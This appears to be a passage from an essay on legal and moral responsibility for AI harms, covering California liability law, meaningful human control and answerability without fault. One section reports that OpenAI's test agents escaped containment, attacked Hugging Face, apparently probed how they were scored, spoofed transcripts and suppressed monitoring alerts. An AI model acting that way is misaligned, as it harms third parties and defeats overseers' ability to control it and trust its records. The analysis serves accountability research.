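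Companies in California can therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted a failure, and this defence works best for the first company to encounter a new kind of failure. It is close to the defence that the legislature banned. A company may not excuse itself by saying that its agent decided to leave a test environment, but it may argue that nobody in the field knew agents would do such a thing. The same evidence could support both claims, so judges will have to tell juries what they may use it for. The section has been in force for less than a year, and there seems to be no published appellate ruling on it yet.

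The legislature worded the ban as if causation and foreseeability were affirmative defences, which a defendant has to prove, but in a negligence case the injured person normally has to prove both. Legislators probably did not intend to change this, since the committee had said that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims.

Some plaintiffs' lawyers respond to the defence before anyone raises it. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), lawyers for Allan Brooks, who blames ChatGPT for a mental health crisis, write that what happened to him "was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case". The organisation's *Winters Complaint* (2026) concerns a man whom ChatGPT allegedly talked out of seeking medical care. His lawyers allege that OpenAI "knew, or should have known" of the risk to vulnerable users, which is the legal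 version of the knowledge condition.

Plaintiffs may be able to avoid part of this dispute if a court treats the AI as a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a US court treating the chatbot Character.AI as a product, making possible claims that do not require proving carelessness.

### Blaming someone else

California juries divide fault into percentages. In the *Cabral* case, the jury assigned 90% to the man who died and 10% to the truck driver. Section 1714.46 lets defendants argue about the fault of any other "person or entity", a phrase that presumably excludes the AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example left a share of the responsibility with software, but a California jury would have to divide that share among people and organisations.

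The division of fault affects how much an injured person receives. In California, each defendant pays only its percentage of the damages for pain and suffering, although each can be liable for all the medical costs and lost earnings. Suppose a jury awards $1 million for pain and assigns 30% of the fault to an AI developer and 70% to a self-employed operator who was supervising the machine. The developer pays $300,000, and the injured person may never collect the other $700,000 from the operator. A company that cannot blame the AI still has a financial reason to blame the operator, so the ban does nothing to prevent liability sinks.

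### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models, with agents it meant to keep isolated from the internet. About 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they gained access to five customer datasets.

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face also concluded that they were after the answers. The independent evaluator METR then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They concluded instead, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the agents'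 main goal, judging by what the agents did and wrote, seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. The investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A transcript alone is therefore not reliable evidence of what an agent did, which is a problem for any system of liability that relies on logs.

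Whether the agents malfunctioned depends on what they were for. Their function in the test was to show OpenAI how well the models could hack inside a closed environment. Attacking an outside company was not part of that function, and a score reveals little about hacking ability if the agents have studied the scoring program, so they departed from their intended function. But a malfunction also requires a fault, and the agents were, if anything, too skilled. The clearer malfunction was in the test environment, which failed to contain them as intended.

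Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, argues that such agents do what people asked, which is to reach a goal by any means necessary. This overstates what people asked for, since a teacher who tells students to pass an exam has not asked them to break into the examiner's office. The *Brief independent investigation* quotes an agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, so the task did not make the attack inevitable.

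It is harder to say whether the agents did what they were *trained* to do. If training rewards high scores, a model could learn to look for information about the scoring even though nobody intended this. The attack would then resemble the answers of the insecure-code models, which came from a disposition that training produced but that was not part of their function. METR's findings fit this explanation but do not establish it, and METR has called for investigations into how training and deployment produce such motives.

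On the present evidence, the agents did not malfunction in the ordinary sense, but they did not do what OpenAI wanted either. Safety engineers would call this a functional insufficiency of the whole test, because its barriers were too weak for agents with these skills. The distinction does not change who has to answer for the attack, since OpenAI was both developer and operator, but it does affect prevention. If the agents were looking for the answers, OpenAI could remove the reason for such an attack by making sure that no other company stored them, but this would not help if the agents were trying to understand the scoring.

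### What California says OpenAI should have foreseen

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it left out safeguards it builds into its public models. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

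Bonta adds that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". Matthias saw unpredictability as a reason not to hold a machine's maker responsible, but Bonta sees it as a reason to expect more care from the maker. Bonta's argument is better when a company knows about the problem in advance, because knowing that it can't predict what its models will do gives it more reason to take precautions. The argument also points to specific precautions, namely better isolation and constant monitoring, so it avoids the weakness in Miller and colleagues' advice to expect the unanticipated.

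OpenAI's precautions support the state on this point. The company was testing how well its agents could break into computers, and it tried to keep them away from other people's computers. It must have known what kind of harm they could do outside the test, just as Microsoft's filters showed that Microsoft expected offensive language from Tay. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that it reasonably believed the barriers would hold, or that nobody could have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate.

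Much then depends on what OpenAI knew before July. Bonta says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Incidents that OpenAI discovered after the attack do not show what it knew beforehand, although they may show what better monitoring would have revealed. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack would be stronger evidence, because if OpenAI saw them and carried on, it can hardly claim to have been surprised.

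*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two further allegations. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both disclosures came after the attack, so they mainly concern what OpenAI should do now. They also suggest that more monitoring may not be enough.

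Hindsight could make the attack look more predictable than it was, as it did with the insecure-code results. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, litigation consultant Jorge Monroy warns companies that jurors may likewise treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. He advises them to document their risk controls.

### OpenAI's reply

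OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

The first point could hurt OpenAI as much as help it. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI can't easily call it unforeseeable. A company also isn't excused just because its competitors are no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tugs carried a working radio, but Judge Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Still, if other labs with good safeguards had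 the same trouble, that would be evidence that reasonable care could not have prevented it.

The improvements since July show that OpenAI took the attack seriously. They do not show whether it was careful enough beforehand.

### Section 1714.46 and the claims in the suit

Bonta's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. It does not cite section 1714.46, which is unsurprising because that section only removes a defence. A plaintiff does not need to invoke it until a defendant blames the AI.

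Even then, the section might not apply to this suit. It concerns AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California, not Hugging Face. The state could argue that the danger harmed the public, but the section would fit a lawsuit by Hugging Face much better.

Bonta has made the same point without citing the section. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Pusateri referred to "misaligned model activity", but he did not offer it as an excuse and went on to describe what the company was doing about it.

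The court may never decide whether OpenAI was negligent, since neither claim is an ordinary negligence claim. Part of the case concerns whether OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which does not depend on whether the attack was foreseeable. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to

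80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

a trivial amount for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a customer. In either case, the court's orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

### Hacking without a hacker

Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, also held that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the federal hacking law. Masnick points out that the hard part is working out which person.

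For the attack on Hugging Face, there may be no such person. The federal hacking law mostly applies to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in. If a group of employees had done the same thing on purpose, they could have gone to prison. This case is closer to Matthias's gap than anything in negligence law is, because carelessness is not enough for a crime that requires intent. Someone may still deserve blame, since people can be blameworthy for taking a risk even if they didn't want the result.

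Legislators could close this gap by making it an offence to test dangerous agents recklessly. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argue this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

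## Meaningful human control over systems of people and machines

Under product liability law, companies must pay for some accidents whether or not anyone controlled the machine. Another response to Matthias keeps control as a condition for blame but changes what counts as control. It comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal decisions, although nobody had explained exactly what the phrase meant.

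Involving a person does not guarantee meaningful human control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has little influence over an attack. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that supervisors may be ineffective when a machine works at a pace and scale far beyond human ability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, therefore proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

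The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an everyday action only if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to go outside, so his behaviour does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from this theory. They treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and apply both requirements to the people and the machine together.

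### Tracking and tracing

A system tracks human reasons if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them, and would also do so in situations that have not occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that sorts photographs of wolves and huskies. To track wolves, the program must label wolves, but not huskies, as "wolf" in a wide variety of surroundings. The program in their example had learned to detect snow. It gave good results because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

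Tracing requires at least one person, somewhere in the system's design or use, who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know they will have to answer for it but overestimate what it can do. Neither group has all the necessary understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

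This differs from Matthias's account, in which a manufacturer hands over control by describing the machine in a manual. Under the new account, the manufacturer hands over control this way only if the manual's readers are able to act on it. A machine can also meet its specification without being under control. The learning elevator may have met its promised average, but it had no overriding timer, so nothing in the building responded to the obvious reason for sending the executive a car.

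People can also have some control over a machine from far away. Legislators, for example, have some control over a self-driving car that obeys traffic law, because the car would drive differently if they changed the law. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this view of control with that of engineering control theory, which focuses on the causal connection between a controller and a machine.

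Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard the attack as under her control, and she is culpable. This seems right, but the judgement depends on whose reasons count as relevant. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons and not to those of the civilians it endangers. Two people who agree on every fact about a machine could therefore still disagree about whether it is under control.

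### Four responsibility gaps

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can create gaps in four kinds of responsibility:

| Kind of responsibility | The gap | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | People act wrongly but have a legitimate excuse, so it would be unfair to blame them | Many people and companies involved; behaviour that changes with new data; opacity |
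| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor relies on a diagnostic program | Opacity; trade secrets; long chains of decisions |
| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens | Discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies; agencies exchange data from many sources |
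| Active responsibility | People do not recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm | Engineers are unsure of their social role; poor training; pressure from superiors |

Machine learning is only one of many causes of responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that another is the problem of many hands. A welfare office could create a gap in public accountability by using a program that follows fixed rules, if the contractor who wrote it refuses to disclose the rules. Better methods for interpreting neural networks would not help people who lost their benefits because of such a program.

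It is also unclear whether the culpability gap exists. If nobody could reasonably have predicted or avoided an accident, it is hard to see who acted wrongly. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) denies that there is a gap. When an attentive driver within the speed limit kills a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road, the death is terrible, but nobody deserves blame for it. Khomkhunsorn argues that when somebody was careless, partial or indirect control is enough to blame them.

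Khomkhunsorn sets the knowledge condition aside because people who deploy self-driving cars or autonomous weapons can foresee a risk to life. This is reasonable for cars and weapons, but it does not cover surprises like the insecure-code models' answers.

Khomkhunsorn thinks the more urgent problem is that people who rely on automation stop seeing its results as their own. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's category of active responsibility is useful here, although "gap" is a misleading word for it, because if a manager neglects a duty to prevent harm, the manager is to blame.

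### A driver who must take over

Suppose a car can steer and brake by itself on motorways. It is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its cameras detect a closed lane and a road worker 120 metres ahead. The program cannot handle roadworks, so it sounds an alarm and holds its speed until the driver takes over. She has been reading a message and has

120 m ÷ 30 m/s = 4 s,

but she needs six seconds to look up, understand the situation and react. The manual told her to watch the road and take over when the alarm sounds. The car did what its specification said, so the functional framework makes her responsible.

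Tracking fails in this case because neither the car nor the driver responds in time to the worker's presence, which is a very strong reason to stop. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between "proximal" reasons, such as a reason to brake now, and "distal" reasons, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond well to proximal reasons for hours and still not serve the driver's plan. This car fails to serve that plan too, because it does not slow down as soon as it meets something it cannot handle.

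Tracing fails as well. The driver knows that others will hold her responsible, but she does not know how little time she will have. The engineers know about the four seconds but believe that the driver is responsible once the alarm sounds.

A simple change would make the car respond to the worker. If it brakes at 5 m/s² when it sounds the alarm, it needs

30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 90 m

to stop, so it halts 30 metres short of the worker even if the driver does nothing. The car's perception is no better than before. Engineers would still have to consider the traffic behind it, perhaps by making the car slow down earlier whenever the driver looks away.

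To meet the tracing condition, the manufacturer could put one engineer in charge of the rules for handing over control, give that engineer the authority to change them, and make clear that he or she answers for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest training and licensing drivers for automated cars. This would teach the driver about the four seconds, but four seconds would probably still be too short. They also suggest giving automated cars separate lanes, which is similar to Robbins's idea of putting a machine in an envelope.

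Real drivers have similar problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a study of 103 Tesla users by Suryana and colleagues, who used tracking and tracing to find mismatches between what drivers expected and what happened, and cases where drivers did not consistently follow the rules for using the system. The method can show where control fails but does not produce a compliance score, so a regulator could not use it alone to decide whether a car has enough human control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* says that supervisors do badly because they get too little information and time, and because they tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes.

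### From the artefact to the system

The change to the car's braking solves a problem that no part of the car had by itself. It arose from the combination of a program, a distracted driver, a manual and a company's assumptions. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel takes such combinations as the unit of analysis and calls them sociotechnical systems. As Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, explain, a traditional system of this kind has three building blocks, and AI adds two more. In the motorway example, they are:

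- technical artefacts, such as the brakes and cameras;
- people, including the driver and the engineers;
- institutions, meaning social rules such as traffic law and licensing requirements;
- artificial agents, here the program that drives the car and may adapt to what it encounters;
- technical norms, which regulate what artificial agents do, such as a rule to brake when the alarm sounds.

A program cannot understand a technical norm in the way that a driver can understand a speed limit and decide to break it, so a person has to answer for a norm that is missing or does not work.

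Kudina and van de Poel illustrate the wider view with an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. Whether it treats people fairly depends partly on its code and partly on whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether their agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. The same algorithm could work exactly as specified in two agencies, and only one of them might treat people fairly. An investigator using the functional framework would look for a malfunction and find none in either agency.

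A drawback of the wider unit is that everyone in a large system can blame someone else. It may also be unclear where the system ends. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote about systems with sharp boundaries, such as a drone or a tank. A diagnostic program that several hospitals retrain on each other's data has no such boundary.

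Systems that keep learning may also lose qualities that their designers gave them. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, proposes "meta-values" for how such systems may change, including reversibility, transparency and accountability. Engineers would build these in as constraints that learning cannot remove. For example, a learning elevator could store earlier versions of itself so that the building's owner could restore one if its performance got worse.

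Van de Poel admits that this will not prevent every unintended consequence. It cannot help the executive who has already missed the meeting, and an old version may not suit a building whose traffic has changed. But it gives people a form of control that does not depend on the ability to predict, which Matthias thought they had lost.

### New technology as a social experiment

If nobody can predict all the effects of a technology, people will discover some of them only by using it. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when there is little operational experience with it, and he regards its introduction into society as an experiment on the public. He draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: people can still change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, it may be too entrenched to change.

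Doctors must get informed consent before they experiment on someone. This does not transfer well to technology, because it may be impossible to identify everyone whom a self-driving car could hit, and a single refusal would block a project that benefits millions. Even the developers may not have the information that people would need to give informed consent. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, therefore went back to the general principles behind three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code. He derived 16 conditions for those who introduce a new technology:

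- To avoid harm, they must first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, monitor the effects while respecting privacy, and be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. They must also contain the risks, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible enough to avoid dependence on the technology, and not undermine society's resilience.
- To do good, they must have reason to expect social benefits and must divide responsibilities clearly.
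- To respect people's autonomy, they must inform the people affected, get approval from democratically legitimate bodies, and let the people affected influence the experiment and withdraw from it.
- To be just, they must exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit. They must also distribute risks and benefits fairly, and make any harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it.

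Uber's tests in Tempe violated several of these conditions. The company cut the number of people in each car to run more cars, which is the opposite of scaling up carefully. Elaine Herzberg was a subject of the experiment, but she had no say in it and no practical way to withdraw.

These conditions, like the precautions Microsoft could have taken with Tay, help with harms that developers cannot foresee in detail. A developer who ignores them deserves blame for doing so, even if the harm comes as a surprise. The condition that people can withdraw is much harder to meet. A pedestrian can avoid self-driving cars only by staying off the streets, so most of the protection from machines in public places has to come from democratic approval and careful scaling.

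### Oversight as an engineering requirement

Engineers cannot build "meaningful human control" until somebody translates it into requirements. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, propose a procedure for software that uses generative AI. Their example is an assistant that reviews contracts for a law firm:

1. Describe the system by how often people can intervene, how transparent it is, and any other important factors. The assistant works mostly by itself, its reasoning is hard to follow, and mistakes could be costly.
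2. Describe each person's role by their authority and by how they interact with the system. A paralegal checks each suggestion, and a senior lawyer monitors the overall process.
3. Compare the system with each role to find possible responsibility gaps. The paralegal has to approve suggestions without being able to trace them to a legal rule. The lawyer supervises a process that is mostly invisible to her.
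4. Write a requirement that closes each gap.

For the paralegal, such a requirement might be that the assistant must cite a rule or precedent for every change, and that nobody can approve a change without opening the citation. Engineers can build and test this, which makes it clearly better than a general demand for oversight. But the paralegal might still open each citation without reading it.

Mao and colleagues compared their procedure with an established method in a user study. Experts gave the documents produced with the new procedure higher average ratings on six of seven quality measures, especially consistency and traceability. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a real industrial project. The experts rated the documents, so their ratings do not show that anyone gained more control over a machine.

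AI agents are harder to oversee because they take many small actions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, but Baum and colleagues argue that existing models of oversight assume clear moments at which a person can step in. They imagine an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor, including mail from students and journalists. If it deals with 40 messages an hour for eight hours, and she spends 30 seconds checking each one, she needs

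40 × 8 × 30 s = 9,600 s,

or two hours and 40 minutes a day. Reviewing only the overall pattern would be quicker, but she might discover too late that the agent had revealed unpublished results.

Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise most of her control in advance. She writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must ask her, lets it work, then inspects its records and revises the rules. She has to spell out for the agent many expectations that a human secretary would pick up through training and conversation. This procedure is a practical way to make an agent respond to distal reasons.

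They recognise that the method can fail through poor specification, poor translation of the rules into the system, an agent that does not comply, or poor inspection. Non-compliance is the most worrying of these after the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents left an environment meant to contain them and some of their records were false. For agents this capable, written rules are useful only if barriers outside the agent enforce them and someone other than the agent keeps the records.

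### Verifying tracking in an opaque system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise holds that the results must be verifiable across contexts. An opaque network is difficult to verify in this way because engineers have to infer from tests what it would do in other situations.

An average score is poor evidence of tracking. Suppose 1,000 test photographs show wolves and huskies, every wolf stands in snow, and only ten huskies do. A program that just detects snow gets 990 right, a score of 99%. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. Suppose testers take 50 photographs of huskies on grass, replace the grass with snow, and find that a program still recognises every husky. The rule of three then puts its failure rate for such changes below about 6%. Testers can verify this way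 that a system responds to the reasons they have thought of, but not that it responds to every reason that may turn out to matter.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer a partial solution. They require the system as a whole to respond to reasons, not each component, so people and simple rules can provide some of that responsiveness. For example, engineers may never know everything that a car's network has learned, but they can verify that the car brakes whenever the alarm sounds. However, they say in a footnote that systems which reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control if nobody can show that the systems still track the relevant reasons. For these machines, their view is close to Matthias's original conclusion.

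Opacity also affects tracing. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* holds that tracing fails if people cannot understand how a system's behaviour unfolds. This is stricter than the original condition, which concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not think blame always requires such understanding. They argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for civilian deaths.

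### A responsible person or a scapegoat

Because tracing requires only one suitable person, a company could try to satisfy it by appointing someone. It might send a test driver on a course, have her sign a statement that she understands the system and her responsibility, and blame her after a crash. The condition would then produce a moral crumple zone, along with documents that seem to justify blaming her.

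The 2018 wording offers limited protection against this because it covers only what people understand, not what they can do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's later version also requires that people be able to comply with their role. They intend it to prevent both scapegoating and impunity. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver in Tempe, met this requirement only in part, because of automation complacency.

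Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the inquiry into the Tempe case beyond the driver by asking whose reasons the system tracked. The car was on the road because Uber wanted to develop its technology quickly and Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that both Uber and Arizona seem to bear some culpability and owe the family and the public an explanation.

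Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of pilots suggests another safeguard. Pilots normally defer to an automatic collision avoidance system but can override it. They have a duty to check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check and later cannot avoid a collision is responsible because of that neglect. Designers have a matching duty not to make the check impossible or unduly difficult. In the motorway example, the driver could not have learned about the four-second limit from the manual, so the engineers and managers who left it out are responsible.

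### Control over the whole and blame for a detail

Even if a company controls its cars as a system, nobody there chose to hit a particular road worker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare relying on a machine with tossing a coin. Someone who settles an important matter by a coin toss cannot blame the coin for the result. This is convincing because the person knew both possible results and accepted them in advance.

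As with Tay, people can be blamed for a detail of what a machine does only if they could have foreseen the kind of harm. A manager who releases the motorway car, knowing that drivers will sometimes have only four seconds to react, can therefore deserve blame for the worker's death. If the company had instead fixed the handover, tested the car thoroughly and introduced it gradually, and the car then killed someone in a way that nobody had reason to expect, the manager would not be blameworthy just because the company had control over the system.

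## Answerability without fault and legal personhood for AI

A person who deserves no blame for an accident may still owe something to the victim. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener bases an account of responsibility on this idea and concludes that accidents with AI leave too many people responsible rather than too few. A more radical proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, so that a court can hold it liable.

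### The lorry driver

Kiener calls his version of responsibility "strict moral answerability". People answer for something, in his sense, by giving their reasons for acting as they did, which an eyewitness cannot do. They are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not careless.

His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck and no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe the regret such a driver feels, but Kiener uses it to argue that the driver is responsible:

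1. A reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. The legal philosopher John Gardner held that it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who had reason to take their children to the beach today, but didn't, should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way.
2. The driver took every reasonable precaution, so he met his obligation. But his precautions had a purpose, which was to keep people safe, and he did not achieve it. There is therefore a next best thing for him to do.
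3. He must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. This would be disrespectful and would harm the parents again.
4. By answering to the parents, he avoids this disrespect. He acknowledges his part in the death and treats them as people who may demand an explanation from him.
5. Answering is therefore part of the next best thing, and the best explanation of what the driver owes is that he is answerable without fault.

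Kiener does not claim this is a proof. The second step stretches Gardner's principle, which is about people who fail to conform to a reason, to cover a driver who did conform to his obligation. The third step is persuasive without that principle, because almost everyone would think badly of a driver who shrugged.

There are other explanations of what the driver should do. David Enoch holds that he is not responsible at first but ought to *take* responsibility. The parents would get much the same conversation on this view as on Kiener's. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable at all, since the accident does not reflect his judgement about anything.

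### Too many people to ask

Kiener then replaces the lorry driver with two people who work on a self-driving car. Carol leads the development of the car's neural networks. She tests them as rigorously as anyone could expect, but an anomaly in the data processing makes the car speed up and crash. Dan, who monitors the car, has innocently chosen settings that also make it speed up. Either cause alone would have been enough to make the car crash.

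Kiener holds that both are fully answerable. He follows Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is like a pie, where each person's slice gets smaller as more people share it. Tibebu and Shemtaga assumed the opposite when they required everyone's shares to add up to 1.

In most accidents, many people make small contributions, none of which is sufficient by itself. Kiener thinks people who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer but are still answerable. Testers, regulators, safety consultants, executives, users and the designers of the car's display all have some obligation to guard against crashes, so AI brings an "abundance" of responsibility.

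Kiener does excuse people whose work would have caused the harm if something else had not. In another version of the story, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a malfunction in Carol's backup safety system would have made it speed up if Dan's settings had not. Kiener concludes that only Dan has to answer. But a backup is supposed to work when something else fails, and Carol's did not, so the victim could fairly ask her why. Kiener sets aside the difficulties about omissions, although many engineering failures are omissions, like the missing limit on waiting times in Matthias's elevator.

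This abundance creates a dilemma because there are too many people to hold all of them answerable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. If 300 people worked on the car and each spent half an hour with the victim, the meetings would take 150 hours. Kiener suggests that people can volunteer to take responsibility. In doing so, they permit others to demand answers from them, so nobody has singled them out unfairly.

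It is not arbitrary to begin with the people who made the most important decisions, so the second half of the dilemma is less serious than it looks. Kiener himself allows that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. A greater danger is that a company will pressure a junior employee to volunteer to answer. That person could become a moral crumple zone, even though answering does not imply guilt.

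Critics may reply that the real gap is about blame. Kiener answers that once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, they no longer need blame unless the answers reveal a fault. This seems right for an accident in which everyone was careful, but it does not settle whom to blame in a case like Uber's, where investigators found many faults spread across an organisation.

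### Parents and engineers

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts the gap that Kiener denies. Goetze grants that nobody deserves blame for the harm autonomous systems cause, but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for it. Goetze models this on vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for the behaviour of someone or something else.

Goetze thinks that engineers have a "moral entanglement" with the systems they develop, similar to the connection parents have with their children. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, people expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. A stranger at the next table might only scold the child, but parents who did the same would have failed to grasp something about being a parent.

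This proposal covers fewer people than Kiener's but requires more of them, because the parents help as well as talk. It also explains why engineers may take some of the credit when a system does good. Goetze points out that strict liability has no equivalent of praise and does not establish how to judge the person who has to pay.

The comparison with parents is limited because parents can correct their child the next day, while an engineer may have changed jobs and lost access to the code. Goetze's premise that nobody deserves blame is also too general, since Microsoft and Uber could have taken obvious precautions.

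### Redesigning the concept

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, think that the dispute over the gap is partly about what "responsibility" means. If it requires strong control, there is a gap, but if it requires something weaker, there may be none. They propose choosing whichever version of the concept serves people best, and they list six things people use it for:

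- evaluating a person's conduct;
- working out who has to explain a harm and prevent another;
- expressing and teaching moral norms;
- deciding what treatment people deserve;
- giving people an incentive to behave well;
- deciding who pays compensation.

They compare Matthias's demanding idea of control with Sven Nyholm's proposal that people are responsible for a machine they start, supervise and can stop. They argue that Nyholm's version serves these purposes at least as well. The argument is convincing for explanations and compensation, because society can ask a supervisor for either without assuming the supervisor controlled every detail.

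It is less convincing about what people deserve. Himmelreich and Köhler give two examples. In one, an adult initiates a bank robbery with a child, who then badly injures a bystander. In the other, someone presses a button on a machine that has a small chance of killing a person and no other use. The adult and the person who presses the button both deserve punishment without having had strong control over the result. But both did something wrong, so the examples do not show that a careful supervisor deserves blame. Himmelreich and Köhler suggest that people could revise the concept of desert too, but changing the word's meaning would not make it fair to punish Carol.

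There may also be limits to how far the concept of responsibility can be redesigned. Van de Poel, in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, argues that designing generic concepts, which have no clearly defined function, is problematic. Responsibility seems to be a generic concept, since Himmelreich and Köhler found six functions for it. It seems easier to keep the concept and divide its functions, so that Carol explains, her employer pays, and nobody is blamed unless somebody was at fault.

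### What a careful engineer owes

Suppose Carol's car breaks a cyclist's leg, and an investigation confirms that she did everything right. On Kiener's view, the cyclist may still ask her to answer for the accident, and she then has to. She should acknowledge her part in it, explain how she tested the system and why she thought it safe enough to release, and assure him that she takes his safety seriously. He is entitled to hear this from her even if the investigators have already told him, although a few sentences may then be enough.

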